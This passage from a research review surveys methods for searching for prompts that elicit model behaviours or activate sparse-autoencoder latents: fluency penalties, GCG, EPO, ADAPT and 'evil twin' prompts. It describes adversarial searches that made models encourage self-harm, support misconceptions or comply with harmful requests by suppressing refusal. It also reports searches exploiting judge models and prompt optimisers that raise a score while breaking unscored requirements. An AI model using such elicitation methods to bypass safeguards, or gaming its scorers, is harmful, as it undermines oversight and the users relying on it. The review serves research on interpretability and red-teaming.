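In some runs, the second stage taught the writer mainly to put the desired text into the prompt, for instance after the words "repeat after me". One target in the web-text task was a passage describing the red panda as the only living species of its genus and family. The DPO-trained writer produced a prompt that contained almost the same sentences.

The fluency term does little against this trick, because a copy of a fluent text is itself fluent. The earlier searches banned the target's words. Li and colleagues instead rely on the third stage, which penalises repetition once an earlier version has learned it. For the red panda, the next version wrote a list of facts, such as common names, size and weight. The one after that wrote a news item about a genetic study, which led into a description of the animal.

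They tested the writers on 4,096 passages. DPO cut the entropy of the prompts from 0.90 to 0.40, while the combined writers from all rounds reached 1.43. The best prompts from the combined set also made the desired text more likely than DPO's best prompts did, with a mean log probability of −0.53 compared with −0.62. The second round alone did worse than DPO on this measure, and its fluency also dropped. Both recovered in later rounds.

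Li and colleagues regard repetition as a valid strategy, but they don't want to find it every time. For a researcher looking for the circumstances in which a model would produce the text unprompted, repetition is clearly a shortcut.

### Natural prompts and a judge's mistakes

For behaviours broader than producing an exact text, Li and colleagues had a language model judge whether a response met a written criterion. They took 3,600 criteria from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, with the aim of making the model support the false answer. Another 3,804 described symptoms from the DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual. One writer produced a response that the judge would accept, and another then produced a prompt that would lead to that response.

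With 25 attempts per criterion, the full method succeeded on 85.2% of the misconceptions and 80.7% of the symptoms. Most of this success did not depend on optimisation, since writers trained only to imitate text already reached 81.7% and 75.5%.

Some of the published examples are better evidence of hallucination than others. To elicit the claim that red angers bulls, the writer asked which sights and sounds matadors use to provoke the bull. The model answered that the movement and colour of the cape are meant to trigger the bull's instinct to attack. The question does not mention red, so the misconception came from the model. To elicit the claim that a vampire's bite turns people into vampires, the writer wrote a first-person horror passage narrated by someone who has been bitten, and the model continued the story. Li and colleagues count both as hallucinations, but the vampire example mainly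 shows that the model continues fiction when given it.

The symptom examples have a similar problem. Two of the prompts ask the model to rewrite a passage from the perspective of someone who struggles to let go of things or whose home is cluttered. A model can follow that instruction without having any such tendency itself. The paper lists these prompts under a criterion about compulsive skin-picking, though they are plainly about hoarding, so either the label is wrong or the search found a related disorder. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the search exploited the judge in some cases, and they suggest giving judges tools or external databases.

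### Rewards for rare behaviours

Some behaviours are so rare that they would almost never appear while a writer is being trained. Suppose a prompt leads to the behaviour once in 100,000 responses, and a better wording raises that to once in 10,000. A batch of 100 responses will contain no example about 99.9% of the time with the old wording and 99% with the new one, so training would almost never reward the improvement.

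Transluce, a non-profit lab where several of Li's co-authors work, addressed this in *Surfacing Pathological Behaviors in Language Models*. Schwettmann (2025), in *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, explains that the method samples from a separate proposal model to obtain a smoother reward. The reward is a lower bound on how strongly the target model tends towards the behaviour, which Transluce calls the propensity bound, or PRBO. A standard bound of this type is

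$$\log \sum_y p_m(y \mid x)\, r(y) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\big[\log p_m(y \mid x) + \log r(y) - \log q(y)\big],$$

where $r(y)$ is the judge's score for a response, between 0 and 1, and $q$ is the proposal model. It holds because the logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms. If $q$ often produces the behaviour, the program can check how probable those responses are for the target model under each wording of the prompt. It can thus tell the better wording from the worse one even if neither has produced the behaviour yet.

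According to the summary on *3b1b Talent*, a recruitment site run by the mathematics video channel 3Blue1Brown, Transluce trained writers to produce realistic prompts for Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models. This revealed previously unknown behaviours, including models encouraging self-harm in response to ordinary-seeming prompts. The bound rewards only the behaviour, so realism has to come from the writer or a separate check.

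Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues (2026) collected more than 1,300 patterns of unexpected behaviour in six open-weight models, each elicited by a single user prompt, in *WeirdChat*, a later Transluce project. They found the prompts partly by evolving them with access to the model's internals and partly by generating and testing a large number. A judge model scored each response with a series of yes-or-no questions.

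The searches often exploited gaps in those questions. For example, an early judge counted advice to apply ice to the skin as encouragement of self-harm. Chowdhury and colleagues had people label the transcripts the search found, revised the questions wherever the judge disagreed, and repeated this until the two matched consistently. This keeps false alarms from counting as successes, but a genuine success may still reveal little about why the model behaved as it did. An English question about throwing one person out of an overcrowded lifeboat made DeepSeek-V4-Flash answer in Russian. The prompt is readable, but Chowdhury and colleagues do not yet know why it has this effect.

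### Natural texts against edited ones

The strictest constraint limits the search to passages from a corpus. These passages don't need to be scored for realism, because someone has already written them. The method is then the same as the usual search for maximally activating examples.

Graham and colleagues compared corpus passages, GPT-4o's texts and edited prompts on SAE latents. They picked 205 latents by hand from Gemma Scope and from Llama Scope, a similar collection for Llama 3.1 8B, leaving out those that fire on more than 2% or fewer than 0.001% of tokens. They sorted the latents on three properties:

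- how often the latent fires
- how varied the vocabulary is that activates it, from a single word to many related concepts
- whether it fires on single tokens or across a whole paragraph

Each property had three levels, and every one of the 27 combinations had at least two latents. The set included latents for question marks, references to celebrities and German text.

EPO and its variants ran three times per latent, each time starting from random web text. The main score was the highest activation on any token, and only texts with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9 counted. The table below gives the share of latents on which one method beat another, both for this target and for the mean activation over all tokens.

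| Comparison | Highest activation as target | Mean activation as target |
|---|---|---|
| EPO beats GPT-4o | 97.3% | 75.5% |
| EPO beats corpus examples | 95.1% | 67.3% |
| EPO-Assist beats EPO | 57.0% | 48.5% |
| EPO-Inpainting beats EPO | 60.0% | 53.5% |
| EPO-Inpainting beats corpus examples | 96.9% | 50.0% |
| GCG beats EPO | 6.3% | 68.4% |
| Corpus examples beat GPT-4o | 81.3% | 73.7% |

These figures probably do not cover all 205 latents. The results for highest activation match those in an appendix on the 102 Gemma Scope latents, except that in the appendix EPO beats corpus examples on 95.9% of latents. That figure is more consistent with corpus examples winning on 4.1%. The main comparison therefore seems to omit the Llama Scope results.

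GPT-4o's results cover even fewer latents. It had a text within the cross-entropy limits for only 75 of them, and EPO won on 73 of those. The limits excluded more than half of the 612 texts that GPT-4o wrote, many of them perhaps for being too predictable. Even with every text included, GPT-4o's average score was 0.68, against 3.33 for EPO. These averages are only a rough guide, because one corpus example scored 35 even though a score of 1 is meant to equal the highest activation in the corpus.

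The advantage of the two EPO variants over plain EPO is much less certain. The 95% confidence interval for EPO-Inpainting's 60% runs from 50.5% to 69.6%, and the interval for EPO-Assist's 57% includes 50%. Both variants gained most on latents with a varied vocabulary, where GPT-4o and the corpus examples reached only low activations.

### When mean activation is the target

With mean activation as the target, GCG beat EPO on 68.4% of latents even though it has no fluency penalty. It also beat EPO-Assist on 62.7%, EPO-Inpainting on 59.8% and the corpus examples on 75.2%. These comparisons still applied the cross-entropy limits, and GCG had a text within them for 98 latents.

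Graham and colleagues noticed a cluster of GCG prompts with fairly low cross-entropy and high mean activation, but did not explain it. One possible explanation is repetition. Repeating an activating token many times raises the activation at many positions and also makes the prompt more predictable. When the target is the highest activation instead of the mean, one strong token is enough, so repeating it doesn't help.

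EPO-Inpainting has the opposite difficulty, because the words that LLaDA adds to make a sentence readable may lower the mean activation. It did no better than real passages on mean activation, and EPO-Assist beat it on 64.4% of latents. Graham and colleagues prefer to target the highest activation, partly because Neuronpedia's examples are chosen that way. But the mean may be a more sensible target for a latent that responds to the language of a whole paragraph.

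### What GPT-4o missed

GPT-4o's texts activated four in five latents less strongly than the corpus examples did, although it had Neuronpedia's top examples in front of it. Sometimes the latent's description was misleading. One latent fires mostly on the number "1", but its Neuronpedia description does not make this clear, so GPT-4o wrote texts about the wrong thing. The corpus examples for another latent suggested that it responds to recent celebrities, but they were too narrow, since EPO and its variants got stronger activations with famous people from the past.

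Researchers working on better descriptions have found the same fault. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) cites a latent that Neuronpedia describes as being about "lasting, enduring, eternal states", but whose strongest activation consistently falls on the word "forever". A careful writer could follow that description and produce a good paragraph about eternity without using that word.

*SAEExplainer* (2026) tested the consequences directly. Texts written from one latent's description, "web development instructions", did not activate it at all. Texts written from a sharper description, which named the Dart programming language and some of its objects, activated it strongly. Neuronpedia described another latent as third-person singular verbs, but its real trigger was the word "Hates" in film titles. These are selected cases, so they do not show how often descriptions fail. They do suggest that GPT-4o lost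 partly because it lacked information, not because of natural language as such.

The comparison between GPT-4o and EPO does not isolate the effect of restricting the search to natural text, because GPT-4o wrote without feedback, while EPO measured the activation of every candidate and also had gradients. A language model that received activation scores but no gradients would be a fairer test of what natural text can achieve. The table includes no such model, and none newer than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024. *SAGE* has the kind of feedback that such a test would need, but it aims to explain latents, not to find the text that activates them most.

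A stronger writer would not change EPO's result against the corpus, because that comparison involved no writer. EPO's texts activated about 95% of latents more strongly than real passages did, at least when one strong token was enough. But a cross-entropy limit of 9 allows a perplexity of about 8,100, so much of that advantage may come from texts that nobody would write.

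## The case that fluency constraints are unnecessary for internal targets

Text that nobody would write is a problem for a feature search only if it tells the researcher less about the feature, and Cardoso and colleagues doubt that it does. They point out that fluency constraints come from research on attacks against chat models. Attackers want fluent prompts partly because some developers block high-perplexity inputs, but nobody blocks the prompts in a feature search.

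### What an internal target specifies

Their main argument is that a model can produce the same output through different mechanisms. For instance, a prompt may make a chat model comply with a harmful request by suppressing the internal direction that leads to refusal, by hijacking the model's attention, or by doing both. The search measures only whether the model complies, so its success does not identify the mechanism.

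A search on an SAE latent has less freedom, because each prompt is scored by that latent's activation and can succeed only by acting on it. Cardoso and colleagues conclude that the target itself makes the result specific, so the text does not have to be readable.

This is convincing about where in the network the effect occurs, but it doesn't establish which texts can cause the effect. A latent fires when the model's internal vector points far enough in a certain direction, and different texts can produce many different vectors that do so. These texts all contain the intended trigger only if the latent represents a single concept even on very strange inputs. Cardoso and colleagues themselves note that the directions of different latents overlap, so latents can interfere with each other, especially at low activations.

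Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, tested how easily a small edit to a text can change an SAE's latents. They adapted GCG to replace or add a single token. Some attacks aimed to activate a latent that was inactive on the original text, such as one that responds to sports stories when the text was about business. In most scenarios, such edits could manipulate the latents without much effect on the underlying model's activations. A text can therefore activate a latent without being about the latent's concept.

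This counts only partly against a feature search, for two reasons. Li, Srinivas and colleagues assume that changing one token changes the meaning only slightly, but adding "football" to a business headline ought to activate a sports latent. Their attacks on single latents also count as successful once the activation rises above zero, whereas a feature search looks for the highest activation, and strong activations may be much harder to fake than weak ones.

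### Whether a penalty helps the search

Cardoso and colleagues distinguish two things a fluency penalty might do. It might act as regularisation, keeping the search from getting stuck on gibberish with a low activation. It might also help interpretability, by ruling out prompts that score well but from which the reader learns nothing.

They tested regularisation on 50 latents, chosen mostly because plain GCG had trouble with them. They measured a latent's difficulty by dividing its highest activation in the corpus by its average activation during a run, taken over all steps and six parallel prompts. They took 15 latents from the hardest fifth and five from the easiest. All 50 came from the last three of the six layers they studied.

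They then reran GCG on these latents with $\lambda$ set to 0.3, 1, 3 and 9. The higher values hindered the search across the whole set. A penalty always pulls the search away from activation to some extent, and here it did not prevent enough dead ends to make up for this.

However, the penalty was at full strength from the first step, so a search that starts from unreadable text has to make that text fluent before it has found anything worth keeping. Cardoso and colleagues acknowledge that the result is weak evidence about penalties that become strong only later, like the one in their own method.

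### Whether a penalty makes prompts clearer

For interpretability, three raters scored prompts for 60 latents. These were the 50 from the first experiment and ten more on which a search had exceeded the corpus maximum. For each latent, the raters saw one prompt from plain GCG, one from GCG with $\lambda = 1$ and one from ADAPT, in random order. They used this scale:

1. The prompt has no discernible pattern.
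2. It is in the right general area of meaning, but otherwise uninterpretable.
3. The pattern is understandable in context, but not from the prompt alone.
4. The pattern is clearly there but differs from the corpus examples, for instance in language.
5. The pattern is obvious and matches the examples.

The raters agreed moderately, with a Krippendorff's α of 0.650, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

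For plain GCG, the correlation between activation and rating was 0.645. Prompts whose activation exceeded the corpus maximum were overwhelmingly interpretable, although the search did not favour readable text. At lower activations the relationship was less clear. Adding the penalty did not significantly change the ratings and only seemed to narrow their spread slightly. ADAPT's prompts got significantly higher ratings than the others.

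These results support a modest version of the argument, which is that when an unconstrained search does very well on a latent, the prompt usually contains something a person can recognise. But the raters could also see an explanation of each latent, along with the corpus examples. The researchers had written these explanations themselves because some patterns were hard to infer. Someone investigating an unknown latent has no such explanation, and would probably learn little from a prompt that scored 3. A test of discovery rather than recognition would require raters to describe the latent from the prompt alone.

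The correlation may also exaggerate how well activation predicts clarity. The ten extra latents all had very high activations, and adding cases from one end of a range tends to strengthen a correlation. Some latents are probably also easier both to activate and to interpret. For example, if a latent responds to a single common word, a search can activate it strongly and a reader can recognise the word. A correlation across latents therefore does not show that a higher activation on the same latent would give a clearer prompt.

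The finding about the penalty is weaker still, because the raters saw only one strength of it. Cardoso and colleagues report that activations tend to be much higher in late layers, where most of the rated latents came from. For a latent with a corpus maximum of 80, lowering a prompt's cross-entropy from 10 to 6 with $\lambda = 1$ changes the objective by only four units, or 5% of that maximum. The penalty may have been too weak to make the text more readable, but this can't be checked because the paper doesn't report cross-entropies for the rated prompts. Stronger penalties hindered the search, but nobody rated the prompts they produced.

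One of the three raters was also an author and might have recognised a method's style even though the order was randomised. All the latents came from one small model, Gemma 2 2B.

### The fluency built into ADAPT

ADAPT itself still uses fluency. It starts with 5,000 single tokens and extends the most promising ones by beam search, which keeps several of the best partial texts at each step, adding tokens that the model gives a high probability of coming next. It also inserts likely tokens in the middle of a text, because it measures the latent's activation at the last position and a search that could only add to the end might get stuck repeating one word. For a latent that fires only on "foo", such a search would produce "foo foo foo", when a better context before a single "foo" might raise the activation more.

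The main search then runs for 25 rounds. In about half of them, ADAPT swaps tokens using the gradient, as GCG does, and in the rest it draws replacements from the model's predictions. It divides its ten prompts into three groups and always keeps the two best in each group, so that minor variations of one prompt can't displace all the others.

A fluency penalty gradually comes into force during the search. At round $t$ its strength is

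$$\lambda_t = \frac{\lambda_{\max}}{1 + e^{-s(t - t_{\text{mid}})}},$$

where $t_{\text{mid}}$ is the round in which it rises fastest and $s$ sets how steep the rise is. In the experiments, $\lambda_{\max}$ was 3. The user can also set a threshold $\tau$, so that a prompt $x$ with activation $f(x)$ and cross-entropy $H(x)$ scores

$$f(x) - \lambda_t \max(0,\; H(x) - \tau).$$

With a threshold of 6, for example, a prompt with a cross-entropy of 5 would have no penalty, while one with a cross-entropy of 8 would lose six units when the penalty is at full strength. After the search, ADAPT returns the surviving prompt with the highest activation, regardless of its fluency.

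ADAPT reached a higher activation than GCG on 70.4% of 486 latents. It beat EPO on 78.6% and BEAST, an earlier method that uses only beam search, on 84.0%. These comparisons don't take fluency into account, and they don't show which part of ADAPT led to the higher activations. Cardoso and colleagues don't report results for ADAPT without the penalty, or with the penalty and a random start.

Another of their experiments suggests that starting from a fluent prompt helps. They ran GCG on the hard latents from two starting prompts, one written by the model and one made of random tokens. The model-written prompt led to a higher activation in 62% of cases. But they chose the best and worst of six starting prompts from the main comparison, so the advantage may be partly specific to these two.

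GCG also beat EPO on 63.2% of latents, but this is poor evidence against EPO's penalty. GCG optimised six prompts independently and reported the best one, whereas EPO spread its six over different penalty strengths. Cardoso and colleagues say this partly explains the gap. They also ran EPO for 50 rounds, while Thompson and colleagues used 300.

Even with these sources of fluency, ADAPT's prompts are often not sentences. In a short experiment, it searched for text that would activate two latents together, one about Marvel films and one about magnets, and found "times aanki Stark magnet first unveiled as the". Tony Stark is a Marvel character, so "Stark magnet" combines the two concepts. A reader can ignore "aanki" and still learn what both latents respond to.

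### Unreadable twins of ordinary prompts

A separate line of research has examined how much meaning unreadable prompts can carry. Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, took an ordinary prompt $x^*$, collected 100 responses to it from the chat model Vicuna-7B, and used GCG to find another prompt $x$ that made the same responses as likely as possible. They measured the difference between the two prompts by

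$$D(x^*, x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[\log p_m(y_i \mid x^*) - \log p_m(y_i \mid x)\big],$$

where $y_1, \dots, y_n$ are responses to the original prompt and $p_m$ is the model. This estimates the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when both prompts lead to exactly the same distribution of responses.

For "Name two ways to aerate soil", the search found "Argaacter aerate soil kar két waysierno", with a divergence of 3.7. On average, the original prompt makes its responses about 40 times as likely as this string does. GPT-4, asked to guess the prompt from the responses, suggested "How can I aerate soil in my garden?", which had a divergence of 19.4, a factor of more than 200 million. The garbled string preserves more of the original instruction here, because it keeps "ways" and contains "két", Hungarian for "two", while GPT-4's fluent question drops the request for two methods.

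Melamed and colleagues then added a fluency penalty to make the twins more readable. The prompts became more fluent and contained fewer strange tokens, but in a comparison on 100 prompts, the search without a penalty came closer to the original 70% of the time. Both searches started from GPT-4's suggestions, but not always from the same one. For a question about the first use of atomic weapons, for example, the penalised search started from a much closer suggestion and also ended up closer. Such differences should largely cancel out over 100 prompts.

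They also limited the vocabulary by running Vicuna's tokenizer on a collection of English text and banning every token that did not appear, about 15,000 out of 32,000. This removed most of the odd characters and did not change similarity by a statistically significant amount. The twins still weren't English sentences. One, for a request to define artificial intelligence, begins "Express isolated summary ofbertoificialTelligence".

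A vocabulary limit is a simple way to exclude odd tokens, but it does little for readability. It would also be risky in a feature search, because a researcher who allowed only common English tokens could miss that a latent responds to German or to symbols in code.

The twins often worked on other models too. Melamed and colleagues gave 100 of Vicuna's twins to 14 models and had GPT-4 judge whether each response faithfully answered the original prompt. Responses got the top score 75% of the time for Gemini Pro, 62% for GPT-4 and 36% for Claude 3 Haiku. A string that worked only through a quirk of Vicuna would be unlikely to work on other models. But the twins in this test had started from GPT-4's readable suggestions, and many still contained words from them.

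### Which parts of a twin matter

Melamed and colleagues expected each twin to contain a few meaningful tokens and a lot of filler. They tested this by replacing single tokens with the unknown-word marker. This generally changed the responses more for a twin than for an ordinary prompt, so they concluded that even the garbled tokens mattered. If so, a reader could not safely ignore any part of an optimised prompt.

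Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024), in *Evil twins are not that evil*, reached a less discouraging conclusion by deleting or replacing tokens. Their main experiments used 208 ten-token prompts for the model Pythia-6.9B, each of which had to produce exactly the same continuation as a passage from Wikipedia did. The researchers could shorten 73% of these prompts without changing the continuation, by 2.6 tokens on average. They then tried replacing each remaining token with each of the 10,000 most frequent tokens. For 76% of the remaining tokens, at least one replacement left the continuation unchanged.

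Some tokens were fillers that hundreds of unrelated tokens could replace. Others were keywords with only a few substitutes, usually related in meaning, such as "Iran" for "Tehran". The last token was almost always essential and tended to lead naturally into the continuation. In one otherwise gibberish prompt, replacing "Phoenix" with "Toronto" changed the output from "the largest city in Arizona" to "the largest city in Canada". The order of the tokens also mattered.

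The four authors then labelled the tokens that seemed important to them, and these had a median of two substitutes, compared with 15 for the rest. So people can pick out the important tokens fairly well, although the authors could see the continuation and therefore, like the raters of ADAPT's prompts, knew what they were looking for.

Ordinary prompts also contain a lot of filler. Rakotonirina and colleagues could delete on average 61% of the tokens in the original Wikipedia passages without changing the model's continuation. Gibberish is thus partly a by-product of how models process any text. These results also suggest that feature searches could run without a fluency penalty and afterwards remove every token that the activation does not depend on.

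Readers can't always guess which tokens in an optimised prompt matter most. Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025), in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, trained a small model on children's stories with a tokenizer that keeps words whole. The optimised twin of "Tom was nice and they played together in the grass" is a list of words that includes "Tom", "Bananas" and "goat". The full stop at the end has by far the greatest influence, followed by "Bee" and "dancers". Punctuation often had the most influence in ordinary prompts too. The twins also used tokens that were rarer in the training data, possibly because under-trained tokens give the search a stronger signal.

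### Whole facts in unreadable strings

In *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested whether an unreadable string can convey a fact well enough for a model to answer questions about it. They started with a readable passage, shuffled its words and inserted exclamation marks. They then used a GCG-style search on two small models to change the string so that the models were as likely as possible to translate it back into the original.

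They tested the strings on five other models, using invented facts that the models could not have learned in training. The models answered 98% of the questions correctly from the readable passages and 80% from the optimised strings, but only 54% from the shuffled words the search started with. On simple arithmetic problems, the figures were 88%, 54% and 27%. The search therefore made the strings more informative even to models it had not used, though those models still did considerably worse with the strings than with the readable passages.

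To find out how the models did this, Duan and colleagues removed one token at a time and measured the change in the model's final internal state. Removing words from the original passage changed it most, and removing other tokens had little effect. When they translated intermediate states back into tokens, they found some of the keywords in a more natural order. The internal state also moved closer to that of the readable passage after the model processed the question, so the context helped make the string understandable.

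However, the strings contained many of the original words, and performance was significantly worse when Duan and colleagues excluded those words from the search. Their results are better evidence that models can tolerate noise than that they share a hidden language. If so, this is somewhat encouraging for a feature search, because the useful part of an unreadable prompt is likely to be ordinary words that a person can read.

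### Similar outputs from different internal states

All the searches for twins and unnatural strings targeted outputs, so they do not directly test what Cardoso and colleagues claim about internal targets, but they are relevant to the premise that many mechanisms can produce the same output. Melamed, McCabe and Huang trained simple classifiers to tell twins from ordinary prompts using the model's activations on the last token. The classifiers were highly accurate even when they could use only a few activation values, although both kinds of prompt led to similar outputs. In instruction-tuned models, the predictions read from each layer were similar for both kinds of prompt at first, diverged in the middle layers and became similar again near the end.

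But different internal states need not mean different mechanisms. When the researchers set the most distinctive numbers to zero, in most layers the outputs changed about as much for ordinary prompts as for twins, so the twins did not seem to rely on a separate pathway. A search aimed at a middle layer could tell two such prompts apart where a search on the output could not, but it might still find text that nobody could understand.

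## The case that shortcuts survive in readable text

A fluency constraint can remove unintelligible prompts, but the readable ones that remain may still meet the target through a shortcut. Researchers can mistake such a shortcut for a genuine result, whereas an unintelligible prompt would at least give them reason to suspect a problem.

Suppose 1,000 prompts meet a target. Of these, 900 are unreadable strings of tokens, 60 are readable shortcuts and 40 contain the intended trigger. A filter that removes all the unreadable prompts raises the share of intended triggers from 4% to 40%. Someone who reads five of the remaining 100 at random has about a 93% chance of seeing at least one intended trigger. But an optimiser returns the prompt with the highest score, and that prompt is a shortcut whenever the best shortcut scores higher than the best prompt with the intended trigger.

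If both groups had similar scores, the winner would contain the intended trigger 40% of the time. If the scores in each group follow a bell curve of the same width, but shortcuts score one standard deviation higher on average, that falls to about 4%. The filter would then make the winner readable, but the winner would usually still be a shortcut.

How far this applies to real searches depends on whether shortcuts do score higher, or are easier for the search to reach.

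### Rewriting one sentence of a story

The story task in *ContextBench*, in which the search rewrites one sentence to change a story's last word, gives some evidence on both points. Graham and colleagues used 100 handwritten stories, 61 on everyday topics and 39 that test for biased endings, such as whether an interviewer finds a woman's hijab "apt" or "odd". Each story has one default ending and five alternatives, but the main results use only the first alternative. The search starts from the original sentence and maximises the logit of the alternative minus the logit of the default. The alternative has to be a plausible ending for some version of the sentence, so every story should have a solution that isn't a shortcut. EPO found one for the hiking story, where "yet chose unsuitable gear" explains why Max might end up injured.

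In the healthcare story, a legitimate way to make "rash" more likely than "sound" would be to say that the politician drew up his plan without research. EPO's sentence about shingles worked because "rash" has the same logit whether it refers to haste or to skin. Adding "hasty" and "reckless" to the target would probably prevent this shortcut, since shingles should not make those words more likely. But the shingles sentence is hardly readable, so it is weak evidence about shortcuts in fluent text.

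The burglar-alarm story is a better example. EPO made "vulnerable" the likely ending just by adding "however". The sentence is still easy to read, and a person would also expect bad news to follow. The hiking sentence also contains a contrast, marked by "yet", but it then describes what Max did wrong.

### Twenty stories checked by hand

To see how common such tricks are, Graham and colleagues took a random sample of 20 stories and labelled three types of shortcut.

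| Method | Target word inserted | Word sense switched | Implication reversed by a conjunction |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPO | 8 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| GCG | 8 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| EPO-Assist | 2 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

The paper's text differs slightly from its table on GCG, since it reports only one sense switch and one reversal for EPO and GCG. It also reports that most outputs showed none of these shortcuts. This is true of all the methods combined, but if no output had two labels, half of EPO's outputs and half of GCG's contained a shortcut.

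EPO inserted the target word in eight of 20 stories, as often as GCG did, despite EPO's fluency penalty. With so few stories, the true rate could be anywhere between about 19% and 64%, so the penalty could still have a moderate effect that this sample missed.

EPO-Assist's lower count is suggestive. Fisher's exact test, which measures how easily chance could produce a difference this large, gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.065 for eight against two. The test treats the two sets of outputs as independent, but both methods worked on the same stories. A paired test would give a p-value between 0.03 and 0.11, depending on how many stories had an insertion from both methods, which the paper does not report.

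Even if the difference is real, greater fluency may not be the cause. EPO-Assist's instructions to GPT-4o do not include the target word, so GPT-4o cannot insert it on purpose and may well delete a stray occurrence while editing a sentence. In the baseline, where GPT-4o wrote the sentences by itself, it was given the word and its instructions did not forbid using it. Graham and colleagues mention only one insertion by this baseline, though they give no full count.

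The baseline improved the logit difference by 2.39 on average over all outputs, compared with 2.40 for EPO. If most of the baseline's sentences contained no shortcuts, then shortcuts don't generally score higher on this task. EPO may find them because they take fewer swaps to reach. Inserting the target word takes one swap, whereas an explanation such as "yet chose unsuitable gear" takes several, and the first few may not raise the score.

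### The count that is missing

None of this establishes how often fluent prompts rely on shortcuts. Only 374 of EPO's 940 story outputs (about 40%) fell within the cross-entropy range that Graham and colleagues accept as fluent, compared with 1,597 of EPO-Assist's 2,112 (76%) and none of GCG's. The hand count includes GCG, so it must have covered some outputs outside that range.

If EPO's 20 labelled outputs were typical, about eight of them were within the range. Those could be the same eight that contained the target word, or the two groups might not overlap. The published figures are therefore consistent with almost any shortcut rate among EPO's fluent outputs. They support only the conclusion that adding the penalty did not visibly reduce word insertion. Labelling a few dozen of the 374 outputs would give a much better estimate of that rate.

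### Searches in which every prompt is readable

Some optimisers avoid this uncertainty because a language model writes all their prompts. They search for instructions that improve a model's performance on a task, so there is no hidden trigger to find, but they show what a search can do when its prompts are readable.

*Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?* (2026) tested three prompt optimisers, GEPA, MIPROv2 and TextGrad, on questions that require several steps of reasoning. The prompt also told the model to output only a JSON object, but this requirement did not count towards the score.

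| Measure | Initial prompt | GEPA | MIPROv2 | TextGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly correct answers, with a limit of 1,024 tokens | 19.3% | 62.2% | 63.9% | 54.9% |
| Reasoning before the JSON object, with the same limit | 2.7% | 38.9% | 62.2% | 25.7% |
| No JSON object recovered, with a limit of 200 tokens | 0.7% | 27.5% | 47.0% | 13.9% |

The optimised prompts led the model to reason visibly before answering, although they still contained the instruction to output only JSON. A program could recover the JSON object every time with the higher token limit, but often could not with the lower one, presumably because the reasoning had used up the available tokens.

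This differs from inserting a target word, because the reasoning probably did help the model to answer correctly. With the initial prompt, the model also often failed to follow instructions. It put formatting marks around the object in 370 of 450 outputs, though software can easily remove those. These percentages therefore don't measure how often trigger searches find shortcuts, but they do show that readable prompts can raise a score while worsening something the score doesn't measure.

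*Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (2025) examines a prompt that did especially well on Web of Lies, a set of logic puzzles about who is telling the truth, even though some of its instructions were incorrect. During the search, a language model criticised earlier solutions for giving up too easily and answering "unknown". The optimiser then added the incorrect instructions, and performance improved. Searches more typically produced milder advice, such as trying several approaches before concluding that the answer is unknown.

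Someone who believed this prompt would learn a false rule about the puzzles. The researchers divided the prompt into eight sections and tested it with only one section present, then with one section missing. These tests can show which instructions raise the score, but not whether the instructions are true. Because the researchers picked the prompt for its high accuracy, the case does not show how often such instructions appear.

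### Banning the easiest answer

Graham and colleagues suggest discarding any candidate in the story task that contains the target word or one of a few other banned tokens. The searches for "dog" had already used such a ban. The ban would remove the most common shortcut in the hand count, but Graham and colleagues do not report story results with it in place. Those results can't be predicted from the hand count, because the eight EPO searches that inserted the word would have had to find something else, perhaps a sentence that used no shortcut or a near-synonym.

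Wider bans also exclude good answers. A ban on conjunctions would prevent the "however" trick but also rule out the "yet" in the hiking sentence. Even the target word can belong in a legitimate solution. For example, a new sentence saying that another hiker had been injured on the same trail would give a reason to worry about Max. Feature searches often have no target word to ban, and in a backdoor search the researcher doesn't know the trigger.

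Rahn and colleagues use a broader version of the word ban in their search for queries that make a model act out of character. A filter model estimates how explicitly a query asks for the bad behaviour, and this estimate is part of the score. This is meant to favour surprising cases, such as a request for funny names of academic courses for women, which led one model to suggest sexist titles. A similar filter for stories could penalise any sentence that announces the ending, whatever words it uses. However, the filter would be another model whose mistakes the search could exploit.

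### Choosing something other than the top scorer

Another remedy is to sample prompts instead of always taking the best one. Li and colleagues' ideal writer does this, so it would not return the same trick every time. In their experiments, though, they drew 25 prompts for each target and kept the one that made the desired response most likely. This restores some of the pressure towards shortcuts and makes their penalty on strategies the writer has already learned more important.

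Rahn and colleagues select whole categories of queries by their average score. One model proposes a category in plain language, such as queries in Chinese about family roles, and another writes realistic queries that fit it. The model under test answers them, and a reward model scores how badly each response violates the intended character. Because the scores are averaged, a single odd query has little influence on the result.

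Two search methods found higher-scoring categories of queries than random sampling did in every setting tested. The first trains only the model that proposes categories, so the queries themselves remain varied and natural. The second collects the highest-scoring single queries, has a language model describe what they have in common, and then tests new queries based on that description.

One finding was that questions about the future of technology were far more likely to produce claims of AI supremacy if they were in Chinese and asked for a sequential list. Few people would guess this combination, but it held across many queries, so it is not an accident of one string.

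Averaging has less effect on a shortcut that works reliably. If adding "however" made a bad ending more likely in most stories, the category of sentences ending in "however" would also have a high average.

### When the shortcut is the finding

A reliable shortcut may be worth knowing about, for instance when it shows that a latent responds to certain words rather than to a concept. Graham and colleagues judged such cases by reading the outputs, but they give no rule for telling an informative shortcut from an artefact.

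Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, explain why many latents might respond to wording and offer a way to test it. They studied latents that fire more strongly on step-by-step reasoning than on other text, which earlier researchers had interpreted as representing reasoning itself. In a simplified model, the internal vector for a piece of reasoning is

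$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g,$$

where $v_1$ is the direction of a recurring cue, such as the word "wait", and $g$ is the varied content of the reasoning, spread over many other directions. An SAE has to use few latents, which the model represents as a cost $\lambda$ on each unit of activation. Even if the SAE has learned exactly the right directions, this cost shrinks every coordinate by $\lambda/2$ and removes those that are smaller than that.

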